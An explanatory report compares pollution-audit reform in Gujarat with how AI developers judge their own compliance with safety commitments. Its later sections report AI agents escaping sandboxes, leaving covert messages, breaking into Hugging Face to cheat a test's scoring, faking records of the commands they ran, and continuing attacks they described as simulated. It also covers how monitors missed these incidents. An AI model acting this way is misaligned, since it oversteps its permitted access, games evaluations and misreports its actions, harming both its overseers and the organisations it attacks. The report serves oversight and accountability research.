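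The prices suggest that many auditors did not do the work. At a textile factory, three visits and the laboratory tests would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of 24,000. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). A group of plant owners sued in 2005 to end the audits, complaining that the board never used them, and lost in 2010.

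### The experiment

The researchers worked with the pollution board and studied 473 small and medium-sized plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About nine in ten were textile factories. In 2009 they randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. Whatever the report said, the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so the experiment didn't test how a regulator would fund such a pool.

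Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning anyone. If each visit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who makes 15 visits has a 96% chance of at least one. During the first year, the researchers did not specify a penalty for a bad result.

In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they scored the auditor's reading as

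$$\frac{\text{auditor's reading}-\text{back-check reading}}{\text{standard deviation of back-checks}}.$$

Sulphur dioxide back-checks had a standard deviation of 108 parts per million, so an auditor who reported 38 when the back-check found 92 would score −0.5. The researchers averaged each auditor's scores across pollutants. They paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

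Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The results were not passed to the board or used to set anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare auditors' readings with back-checks under both systems.

### False readings under the two systems

Auditors' readings under the old system were inaccurate, most obviously for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney gases. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

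The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the audits did. An auditor who only wanted to protect dirty plants would have no reason to make a clean one look worse, so many auditors were probably writing down a safe figure without measuring anything.

The next table covers all the air and water pollutants in the last season of the experiment.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
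|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80%. This would also have made a compliant reading much more useful to the board, because only about one in 12 was wrong under the new system, compared with about a third (29 in 85) under the old one. The gap between reported and actual compliance disappeared for air pollutants, but about 11 percentage points of it remained for water pollutants.

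Plants knew in advance when an auditor was coming, so some may have polluted less that day. In the United States, the air near monitoring sites was cleaner on the days when the monitors ran. If the Gujarat plants did the same, even an honest auditor's readings would look too low next to the back-checks, which were unannounced. But plants under the new system also knew the date of their audit, and the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks nearly closed. Advance notice can therefore explain only a small part of the gap under the old system.

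The new system's results do not seem to be due simply to its attracting better auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired it directly. Plants had been assigned to the two systems by lottery, so there is no reason to think the firm's new-system plants were dirtier. When the researchers also compared each firm's readings with back-checks, the estimate again favoured the new system, but it was based on fewer readings and could have been due to chance.

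This comparison also helps to separate honest error from concealment, which studies of companies' own reports can rarely do. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution, because they did so where the plant couldn't dismiss them. Better training would therefore probably not have helped much under the old system. A higher fee might have helped, since 24,000 rupees did not cover the work, but an auditor who was only short of money could have left a reading blank instead of inventing one within the legal limit.

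The new system did not lead more plants to file an audit report. Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed none, so the regulator learned nothing about them from the audits. Some had closed or believed the rules didn't apply to them, but the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants also stayed away. The results barely changed when the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that filed and plants that didn't.

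### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the experiment, puts the overall reduction at 28%.

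Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The average improvement also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated effect shrank by almost half, to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations.

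The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the board was much more likely to penalize them severely. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off a plant's electricity. Above ten times the limit, more than 70% were. Where a regulator never punishes anyone, better audits might not reduce pollution at all.

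The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on cleaning up, and the benefit estimate depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from the pollution.

### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy as a package. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not give each change its own group and still expect a clear result. The main comparison therefore does not show whether one of the four changes caused most of the effect or whether all were necessary.

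The changes to how auditors were chosen, paid and checked probably depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, the risk of being caught in a back-check would have to outweigh the business an auditor could win by being lenient. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money and carry on inventing readings. Duflo and her co-authors cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

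Among the individual changes, accuracy pay has the best evidence of an effect because it began a year after the others. Over that first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system drifted down. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump under the old system. The researchers conclude that accuracy pay made auditors more accurate.

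This part of the evidence is not experimental, and other things changed at the same time. The researchers reassigned auditors at the start of the second year, and some firms that had been too busy to take part in the first year joined. The researchers also showed auditors how their first-year readings would have scored. Just learning that somebody had noticed their errors might have made auditors more careful. The researchers attribute the earlier downward drift to plants polluting less, but some auditors may also have become less careful when their first bad back-checks had no consequences.

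The bonus alone was probably too small to make auditors report honestly. Taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while the highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500. An auditor who considered only that year's income could therefore still have gained about 8,500 rupees per audit by inventing the numbers. Fear of losing future work or their certificate presumably gave auditors the rest of the incentive.

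Back-checks alone may also have made auditors' reports more accurate, though the evidence is tentative. When the colleges began their surprise visits to plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at their other old-system plants. They seem to have realised that somebody might check those readings too.

The researchers warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries, or over periods longer than two years. Back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors, for example. The conflict of interest also exists outside Gujarat. Strobl and Xia (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.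 However, the study did not assign agencies to companies at random.

### What Gujarat and others adopted

The board's leaders approved three of the changes in 2012, leaving out accuracy pay. They needed permission from the High Court, which had ordered the original system, and did not get it until January 2015. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines required both random assignment and double-checking, but Gujarat has adopted less than that in practice.

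| | Old system | Experiment | Gujarat after 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random | At random, by software |
| Payment | By the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a flat rate | By the plant, under the board's fee rules |
| Back-checks | None | 20% of readings | None as of 2019 |
| Accuracy pay | None | In the second year | Not part of the reform |

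According to J-PAL, the software gives neither auditors nor officials any say in who audits a plant. But the plant still pays the auditor. In letters reproduced in Charotar University of Science and Technology's *Revenue generated from consultancy and corporate training during the last five years*, the board assigns the university to audit several plants in 2020–21 and tells each plant to pay it directly. The board threatens legal action against plants that don't pay and auditors who overcharge. The threat against plants protects an honest auditor from losing the fee, but with direct payment a plant could still quietly pay extra.

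As of 2019, officials were still reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects the reason was a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The experiment never tested random assignment without back-checks, so it can't show how well Gujarat's present system works.

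*Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, provides some later evidence. It examined 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019 at power stations, refineries and other industrial plants. Some of the environmental auditors' chimney readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors. Only six audits calculated the plant's total emissions, and five of those totals were wrong. The board had not raised the missing totals with the auditors, and the public could not see the audit reports.

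The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatches, so it doesn't show that auditors had gone back to hiding pollution. Many of these plants were also much bigger than the ones in the experiment. Somebody would have to repeat the back-checks to learn whether the improvement lasted. The board is not well placed to do this because the state abolished 223 of its 728 posts in 2018, while the number of permits it had issued kept growing.

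Officials in the state of Odisha planned to go further than Gujarat in changing how auditors were paid. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board's *Third party inspection of medium risk industries (Orange category)* (2017) proposed that the board choose auditors at random and pay them itself, from a yearly fee of 15,000 or 25,000 rupees per plant. But it also proposed excusing most of these plants from the routine inspections that might have exposed false audits. 3ie found that by 2019 neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also considered the idea, had changed its system. Both still followed national rules that let companies certify their own compliance.

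India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment, bar auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit, and give an official's report precedence if it conflicts with an auditor's. They leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. A government-appointed agency will monitor auditors, but its listed duties do not include repeat measurements. The rules also allow auditors to carry out audits that a company itself assigns, so some companies may still be able to choose their auditors.

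Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The government is more confident. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, described the audits as mandatory for industry and a way to curb illegal mining, according to the news agency ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

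## How AI developers have judged their own compliance with safety commitments

Researchers have scored what AI developers publish, watchdogs have compared new releases with the developers' own rules, and developers have sometimes admitted falling short. Nobody has run an experiment on developers' safety reports like the one in Gujarat. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests, and in one case outsiders could examine the agents' records and write their own account.

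### What the developers promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous capabilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy without the developer's safeguards. The companies also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

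The commitments were loosely worded. They initially covered only models more powerful than any already released, and companies promised to protect children and advance privacy without agreeing on what would count as doing so. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

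The major US developers made a more specific promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Each agreed to maintain and follow a safety framework whose risk tiers would trigger particular safeguards, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these frameworks and alleged violations of them.

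AI developers' safety frameworks use different triggers for action. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for a model that the company classes as "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". xAI's Risk Management Framework bars the company from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK, a rule that is easier to check. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required the company to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place.

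All four companies have their own staff decide whether a trigger applies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, criticises OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) for letting company leaders override the internal Safety Advisory Group. It also finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and finds no procedure at xAI that links a breached threshold to the decision to deploy.

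### One release under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed one threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work or other important systems, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of that report and other materials Anthropic supplied.

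| Step | Who took it | Self-assessed? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model against the threshold | Anthropic | Yes |
| Decide whether the model has crossed it | Anthropic | Yes |
| Approve the release | Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Yes |
| Write the sabotage report and redact the public version | Anthropic | Yes |
| Review the unredacted report | METR | No |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR published its review in March, too late to affect the release. The review assessed an argument about sabotage, a narrower task than certifying that Anthropic had followed its policy.

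Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is the step most exposed to wishful thinking. A developer that places a model just below a threshold avoids the safeguards required above it, much as a US company can avoid reporting a control flaw by grading it one step lower. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Anthropic also had less to gain from placing Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold, because it had already promised to write the sabotage report.

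Two weeks after publishing that report, Anthropic replaced the policy. A later revision of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

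The new threshold for automated research still depends heavily on judgement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power together normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain. Even if everyone agreed that this had happened, Anthropic would have to decide how much of the gain came from AI and how much from hiring more people or buying more chips.

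Anthropic also grades itself on a public list of safety goals. In April 2026 it announced that it had achieved two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. An outsider may be able to confirm that a project exists, but cannot easily judge an internal report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the new documents for making the company more transparent, but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

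Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of its risk reports. The trust can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects.

### Scoring the developers from public evidence

To measure whether companies had kept their promises to the White House, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a company a point for each indicator they found enough evidence for. The average score was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

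Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team then settled the rest. Roughly half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing yes at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was only about midway between that level and full agreement, which suggests that the commitments were hard to interpret even for people who had studied them closely.

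For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the developers.

| Developer | White House commitments | Index: overall grade | Index: safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B− |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | C |
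| Meta | 67% | D+ | C− |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D |

The two scorecards rank the developers similarly, but this is weak confirmation because both rely heavily on what companies disclose. Under Wang and colleagues' method, a company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about how it does so would score zero, while a company that publishes an impressive security policy its engineers ignore could get full marks.

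The 16 companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. Some may have poor security, but others may have withheld details to avoid helping thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a zero on any of the others does not prove that a company broke its promise.

A high score can also mean little. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although half of the 16 did not make models that produce either. Every company also earned a point for having a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to the same government-backed consortium. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance.

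The index includes some direct evidence on models' behaviour, such as their scores on safety benchmarks. But it measures how good a developer's practices are, not whether the developer follows its own rules. Some indicators have little to do with either, such as credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence.

A scorecard can miss failures that have not yet come to light. The index ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment. But an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January, and when the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other unauthorised messages for three weeks. Neither incident was public then, so the experts could not have known about them. These incidents do not prove the rankings wrong, because a developer that tests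 its models more and publishes more will also have more failures to report.

### Lapses that a developer reported itself

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the old one and admitted four shortfalls. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had changed a test of how well models work on their own but had not updated the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as step-by-step reasoning or several attempts. Tests in one area had not been designed to provide the promised safety margin for a sixfold increase in the model's scale.

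Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, but the techniques missing from the tests could matter more. A model that solves 20% of dangerous tasks on one attempt could have a much higher chance of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts, and a determined criminal would try more than once. Anthropic had noted this limitation in an internal report and thought it unlikely that the tests had badly understated the model's abilities.

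Anthropic responded to three of the four shortfalls partly by changing the policy. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the wording on changes to tests, and noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. The changes may have been sensible, since a rushed evaluation can be worse than a late one. But they also made the rules easier to follow, so a later year without lapses would not necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more careful.

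These admissions somewhat resemble the disclosures that American firms make under the EPA's Audit Policy, most of which concern reporting and record-keeping. Anthropic volunteered its admissions without any promise of a lower penalty, though it risked little by disclosing problems it considered minor.

### Lapses that outsiders alleged

Outsiders' allegations concern more important decisions, but the companies dispute most of them. Gallagher describes three releases in which developers seemed to break their own rules.

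In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's safety framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

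OpenAI's interpretation would make the safeguards depend on measuring that kind of independence, which the company said it had no robust way to do.

The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

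That suspicion may be right, but it is an inference from the timing and the test scores. If Google carried out the further evaluations before the release, it may have met its commitment whichever model it was using. Outsiders can't tell, because Google did not publish those evaluations at the time.

A week after adopting its rule on lying, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9% on MASK, above the rule's limit of 50%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for programming. Gallagher counters that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf. xAI may have intended this exception from the start, but a numerical limit loses much of its purpose if the company can announce exceptions after seeing the score.

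A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. On a 1,000-question test, a model that truly lied 51% of the time would score 49% or less about one time in ten. A single result this close to the limit is therefore weak evidence that the model's true rate of lying was within it, but it is not evidence of manipulation.

Outsiders found these cases because the developers had published the rules, the scores or both. Critics could not have found Anthropic's late evaluation or its missing test techniques this way. Publishing precise rules and detailed results gives critics more to check, so a developer with no alleged violations may simply have disclosed less.

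Gallagher also criticises Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause and for writing a separate, thinner framework to satisfy California's law. Anthropic's policy acknowledges using separate documents for legal requirements. Neither decision breaches the policy, but both can make future compliance easier. A list of lapses would not include cases where a developer relaxed a rule before it would have broken it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

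No regulator identified any of these cases. The closest example is an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in August 2026 after its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

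### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran each AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to cut it off from the internet and other agents. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and then a way to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

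OpenAI and an outside team published separate accounts on the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, that the agents were trying to cheat, and that their effort was pointless because OpenAI's scoring system did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

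They differ mainly in what they cover.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' behaviour and motives | Covered | Covered |
| Warning signs during training | Covered | Out of scope |
| Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked | Covered | Out of scope |
| The later break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Covered | Out of scope |
| The quality of OpenAI's investigation | No independent assessment | Out of scope |

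The outside investigators could therefore check what the agents had done, but not how well OpenAI had controlled them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that the agreement with OpenAI set these limits. Greenblatt, who works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took part in the investigation.

OpenAI's account of its own controls is quite critical. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They had the software store rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents created a new board within days.

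Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI alarm led staff to discover what the agents were doing. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. Some staff had seen a warning sign, but it did not reach the people who needed it, so this was a failure of internal disclosure as well as detection.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That may be true, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the calculation gives little idea of how well the monitoring would detect a different kind of failure.

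### How far METR could check OpenAI's records

METR's two investigators and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

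The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Checks like this are useful because they let investigators test whether a company has supplied complete records instead of relying on its assurance.

Some of the records were unreliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in rewriting its records afterwards, but could not rule this out. A financial auditor may worry that managers have altered the accounts, but these investigators also had to worry that the systems they were investigating had altered the records.

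The investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' view of their own actions. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

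METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to do the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR judged that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report mentions. METR admits that it depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. In October 2026, METR also published a review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

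### Anthropic's revised account of its own incidents

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each case, it had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly left connected.

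Anthropic's first assessment was wrong in two ways. It missed a January incident, which the company discovered in August while collecting transcripts to give METR. It also described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they were attacking were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task.

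Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but usually continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

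Anthropic admits that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. Its tests before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less flattering explanation than its original one. But the correction also shows that a developer can misjudge a failure in good faith, even after finding it and deciding to disclose it.

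After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

That is reassuring, but four successes are a small test. A search that catches only 70% of such incidents has a 24% chance of finding all four. The reviewer could also share a blind spot with the models it was checking. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as a simulation.

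Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will be able to examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, and Anthropic will allow those employees to share confidential information. Until METR reports, the explanation of why the models behaved this way is based on Anthropic's own analysis.

### Why there is no error rate

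This evidence doesn't show how often developers wrongly conclude that they have complied. To calculate that rate, someone would need to independently check a set of cases in which developers concluded that they had complied. The known lapses came to light because a developer chose to disclose them, a critic noticed something in public documents, or an attack affected another organisation, so the number of other lapses is unknown.

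Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of undiscovered problems by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a developer's staff find 12 lapses, outsiders find 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The outsiders found half of the 12 that the staff found. If they also found half of all the lapses, there must have been about 20, of which 4 remain undiscovered. In general, if the two searches find $a$ and $b$ lapses and have $c$ in common, the estimated total is

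$$\frac{a \times b}{c}.$$

This doesn't work for the lapses found at AI developers so far, because staff and outsiders have mostly looked in different places. Anthropic's staff found late evaluations in internal records, while the Midas Project compared public rules with public test scores. When two lists have no lapses in common, $c$ is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

The four incidents in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts also cannot serve as an error rate. Anthropic deliberately searched widely, and many of those transcripts probably came from agents that had no way to reach the internet. The search counted break-ins by models, but a developer can breach its safety framework without any model misbehaving, for example by skipping a test.

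## Outside checks on AI developers, compared with designs that have worked elsewhere

California's SB 53 does not require independent checks that would produce an error rate, and neither will New York's RAISE Act when it takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, but it gained that power only in August 2026. Researchers and developers have proposed more thorough checks, but most of these would still let the developer choose who checks them.

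### What the laws require

SB 53 places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. According to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's safety framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its own risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none did.

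Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm generally has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also counts as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, unless it involved that kind of deception.

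The law relies heavily on employees instead of an auditor. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing these risks if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the Attorney General, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. Gallagher contrasts this with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

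New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but New York will have more ways to enforce it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and help pay for the department's work on their disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. They must also keep records for the office to examine. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

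That office could provide a real outside check if it examines the records regularly and knows what to look for. The department already supervises banks and insurers, but probably few of its examiners have tested an AI model.

Gallagher writes that developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept obligations similar to those in the state laws. Homewood and colleagues note that a draft of the code recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their own frameworks, which is again self-assessment. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

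### Testing by governments and evaluators inside laboratories

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has since turned this into licensing in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot judge how good the testing is.

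A proposal for mandatory testing would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore not delay releases. The proposal also relies on private assessors, an industry that hardly exists yet. The institute thinks government staff might do the job faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

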